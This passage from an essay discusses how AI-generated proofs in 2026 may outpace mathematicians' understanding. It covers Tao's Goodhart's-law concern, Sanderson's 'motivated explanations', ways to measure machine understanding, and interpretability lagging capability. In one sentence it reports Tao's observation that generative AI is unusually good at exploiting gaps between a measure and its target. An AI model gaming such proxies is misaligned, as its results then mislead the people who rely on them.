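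In his August essay, Tao connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The goals of mathematics include solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could pursue one or two and leave the rest unstated. AI companies have strong financial reasons to pursue the most quotable goal. Tao also says that generative AI is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is supposed to measure. That applies less to a proof that Lean has checked, since the proof is correct, but it may still give mathematicians little insight.

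Solved problems were never a perfect proxy for understanding. Appel and Haken settled the four-colour problem in 1976 without explaining why every case works out, though such proofs were rare. The medallists are right that a solved problem no longer shows that a person has had an insight. But they offer no measurements for the stronger claim that understanding is falling behind. If people used solved problems to measure both progress and understanding before AI, the old figures can't show how large the gap was then.

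Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters even when the answers are right, because people who lack it can't work out which answers they need. (Technical debt is a programmer's term for the extra work that rushing now creates later.) For example, someone who wanted to know whether a fluid can break down by its own motion might have thought OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations settled the question, unless they understood what difference an outside force makes.

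### How a solution can spoil a problem

An undigested solution could even leave mathematicians worse off than an open problem. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its result, Tao described how this might happen with the Navier–Stokes problem. In his scenario, as summarised in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), a company with enormous computing power runs the whole search internally and keeps the process private. The problem is technically solved, but mathematics gains almost nothing.

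This could happen because much of a hard problem's value comes from the work people do to solve it. The question of whether the equations for fluids can break down gave mathematicians a reason to spend years inventing methods, which is why Tao calls such problems "lighthouses". The answer would change little for engineers and weather forecasters, who already simulate fluids without it. Once the answer is known, fewer people may work on the problem, and if the solution reveals no usable method, nobody gets the ideas that a slower search would have produced. The medallists also point out that supervisors often choose a student's problem mainly for the skills it will teach, so solving these problems by machine could leave fewer people able to understand later proofs.

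On 8 September 2026, Tao added that promising problems have become the scarce resource. Mathematicians used to find them by looking just beyond what current methods could do. This no longer works in many areas because AI has made them uniformly easy, and it is unclear where problems become hard for AI, partly because companies don't publish their failures. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it. Researchers may therefore stop sharing good research ideas, making it harder for others to develop them.

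The response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that people will probably keep trying to understand the most famous problems after they are solved. Within two weeks, people were rewriting the proof, lecturing on it and looking for alternatives. Such interest can last for centuries: Zagier found his one-sentence proof of Fermat's two-square theorem some 240 years after Euler first proved it. Tao's worry seems most serious for ordinary research problems, which might have occupied a doctoral student for three years but aren't famous enough for anyone to revisit once a machine has solved them.

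### Credit for explanations

If solved problems are no longer a good proxy, mathematicians could reward something closer to understanding. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations". As Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, defines it, a motivated explanation mainly answers the question of how anyone would think of an idea. It differs from a proof in several ways:

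- A proof usually begins with definitions, while a motivated explanation introduces a definition only once the reader can see what problem it solves.
- Every statement in a proof has to be correct, while a motivated explanation may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong.
- A proof shows why a theorem is true, while a motivated explanation also shows why it is the right theorem to ask about and what it is for.

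For the damaged chessboard, a proof begins by colouring the squares and counting them, whereas a motivated explanation could begin with a plain board and several failed attempts to cover it. Each time, after 30 dominoes, two squares remain that no domino can cover together. Asking what those two squares have in common leads to the colouring, in which they always have the same colour.

Such explanations take a lot of work. Sanderson considers *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics* one of the best collections of them. Its editor, Timothy Gowers, estimated that it took about half his working time for five years. He said that winning a Fields Medal had made him freer to take it on. Most mathematicians don't have that freedom, because their careers depend on new theorems.

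Sanderson admits that nobody can check a motivated explanation as strictly as a proof, and that there will never be an equivalent of Lean for them. He suggests asking, for each new idea, whether the reader can see where it came from. Judges would sometimes disagree, but this test could supply part of the missing measure of understanding. Someone could record how long after each new result an explanation appeared that specialists agreed passed the test. This measure would also be open to Goodhart's law. If explanations earned people jobs, that would encourage explanations, whether written by people or models, that sound natural but leave out the hardest step.

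Tao and Park have proposed other ways to change the incentives. On 5 September 2026, Tao invited AI companies to compete to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. Park wants mathematical institutes to fund "comprehension residencies", in which people would reconstruct and simplify important machine proofs and produce explanations instead of publications. Residencies would address the shortage of readers more reliably than a competition between companies, because they would directly increase the number of readers.

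### How AI could speed up understanding

The backlog also depends on how long digestion takes, and AI may shorten that time. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) says that he has used AI to better understand ideas that interest him, and that he would be thrilled with the technology if it could be frozen at its present state. The Fields medallists also accept that AI could speed up real understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide. In his October lecture *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes a future in which AI tools sustain the mathematical community and its understanding.

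New theorems can also reduce how much people need to learn. One general theorem may replace a dozen special cases, each with its own trick. Many papers, for example, no longer need to assume the Riemann hypothesis. A large number of new results could therefore make a subject simpler, provided someone recognises which ones are general and reorganises the rest around them.

If AI halved the time specialists need to digest each proof while the number of proofs rose tenfold, the specialists would fall further behind. But AI could save more than half the time. Thurston observed that specialists can explain a new proof to one another far faster than they can read the paper, so a model that answered questions about a proof as well as a colleague does could save a similar amount of time. Thurston was describing people who already shared most of the background, so a reader new to a subject would save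 less.

Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof is an early sign that AI can help people read proofs, so the gap in people's understanding of results need not keep widening. But it may still be widening, because the same models are also producing more proofs.

### Newer models on the same tests

The natural way to track machine understanding is to compare older and newer models on the same questions. A model that has memorised a method without understanding it should score lower when a problem is changed so that the method fails. If scores drop less for newer models, that would suggest the gap is closing.

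Scores near the top of the scale make it harder to judge whether the gap is widening. In a hypothetical example, an older model gets 60% of the original problems right and 40% of the altered ones, while a newer model gets 98% and 92%. The difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to six, but the older model made 1.5 times as many mistakes on the altered problems as on the originals, and the newer one made four times as many. The smaller difference suggests that the newer model has a better grasp of the mathematics, while the higher ratio suggests that a larger share of its remaining errors comes from problems where familiar patterns mislead it.

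The available evidence mostly suggests that the gap has narrowed on school mathematics. When Apple's researchers added irrelevant remarks to word problems in 2024, one of the strongest models lost far less accuracy than the weakest. The test compared models of different strengths at about the same time, so it is only indirect evidence of a trend. Later models may do better partly because developers have trained them on published tests of this kind.

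Results on school problems are weak evidence of whether a model understands a 76,000-line proof. The two rounds of First Proof used research problems, but their rules and questions differed, so their scores don't form a trend. The organisers plan further rounds. Repeating the second round's rules would at least show how capability changes, and asking follow-up questions about each successful proof would also test understanding. Until someone does this, it is an open question whether models' understanding of research mathematics is keeping pace with their ability to produce it. Models are clearly solving harder problems, and solving unfamiliar ones is some evidence of understanding, so there is no good reason to assume that the gap is growing.

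### Interpretability and the pace of capability

People who worry about how well we understand AI models often describe the problem as a race. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but feared that extremely powerful systems might arrive first. He reported that researchers had found more than 30 million features (roughly, the concepts a model uses) in a mid-sized version of Claude. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion, in which case they had found at most about 3%. The AI researchers Horvitz and West gave a similar warning in 2026.

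No single scale measures both capability and understanding, but one can compare the hardest mathematics that models could do with the hardest mathematics for which researchers had worked out how a network does it internally.

| Year | Done by leading models | Method at least partly explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Most school word problems | Addition on a 113-hour clock, in a very small network |
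| 2025 | Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | Addition of two-digit numbers, in a commercial language model |
| 2026 | Open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis | Addition and subtraction as sums, word problems and code, in smaller open models |

Interpretability progressed over these years, since explaining part of a commercial model is much harder than explaining a tiny network built for one task. But the mathematics researchers could explain only went from one kind of addition to another, while models advanced from school exercises to the most famous problem in mathematics. By this comparison the gap has widened, and the evidence is clearer than for the other two gaps. The comparison is rough because it covers only mathematics and only the most difficult case on each side. Researchers might also get better at detecting a dangerous model, which Amodei cared about most,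 without being able to explain how it does number theory.

AI could change the pace here as well. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They scored each description by how well another copy of GPT-4 could use it to predict when the neuron would become active. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models have improved greatly since then, and interpretability has an advantage for automation because a program can test a proposed explanation by changing the activations and checking the result, somewhat as Lean checks a proof.

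If automated researchers become good at this, interpretability research may speed up along with capability. But describing each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them work together, and the networks keep getting larger. People would also have to understand the explanations. Explanations that only another model could process would leave people in the same position as they are now with the Riemann proof.

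### From mathematics to other fields

Mathematics is an unusual place to look for a general trend because correctness is easy to check. Developers can reward models automatically for correct proofs, and mathematicians can accept the results without waiting for an explanation. In most fields, someone has to run an experiment or use their judgement before anyone knows whether an AI system's answer is right.

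Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" in capability too, between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This covers only one kind of research, and Kapoor and colleagues expect models to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the study. But it shows that a model's success with theorems doesn't guarantee equal success on work that can't be scored automatically.

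In the experimental sciences, a backlog may consist mostly of untested hypotheses, which will pile up if AI helps scientists come up with them faster than laboratories can test them. Scientists would not yet know which of these hypotheses were true. The Riemann proof poses a different problem, because mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and want to know why.

Software is more like mathematics, because a program can test code that no person has read. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Teams release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much users have benefited, and concerns are growing about the code's quality and how hard it will be to maintain. Passing tests is a weaker guarantee than a Lean proof, since tests cover only some of the ways people will use a program. Engineers may therefore suffer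 from a lack of understanding sooner than mathematicians do, when something breaks and they have to find out why.

Narayanan also warns that rising productivity is obvious, while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Even before AI, he says, individual researchers were by most measures becoming more productive while science as a whole was slowing down. If he is right, counts of papers or proofs will make a field look healthier than it is, and people may not find out for years.

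Publicity can distort the picture in the other direction, because an unexplained proof of a famous theorem makes a better headline than an algorithm its authors understood before they released it. Companies' silence about failed attempts also exaggerates the gap by making AI look more capable than it is. To correct for this, researchers could randomly sample the AI results released each month, including the obscure ones, and ask specialists three months later which ones they can explain.
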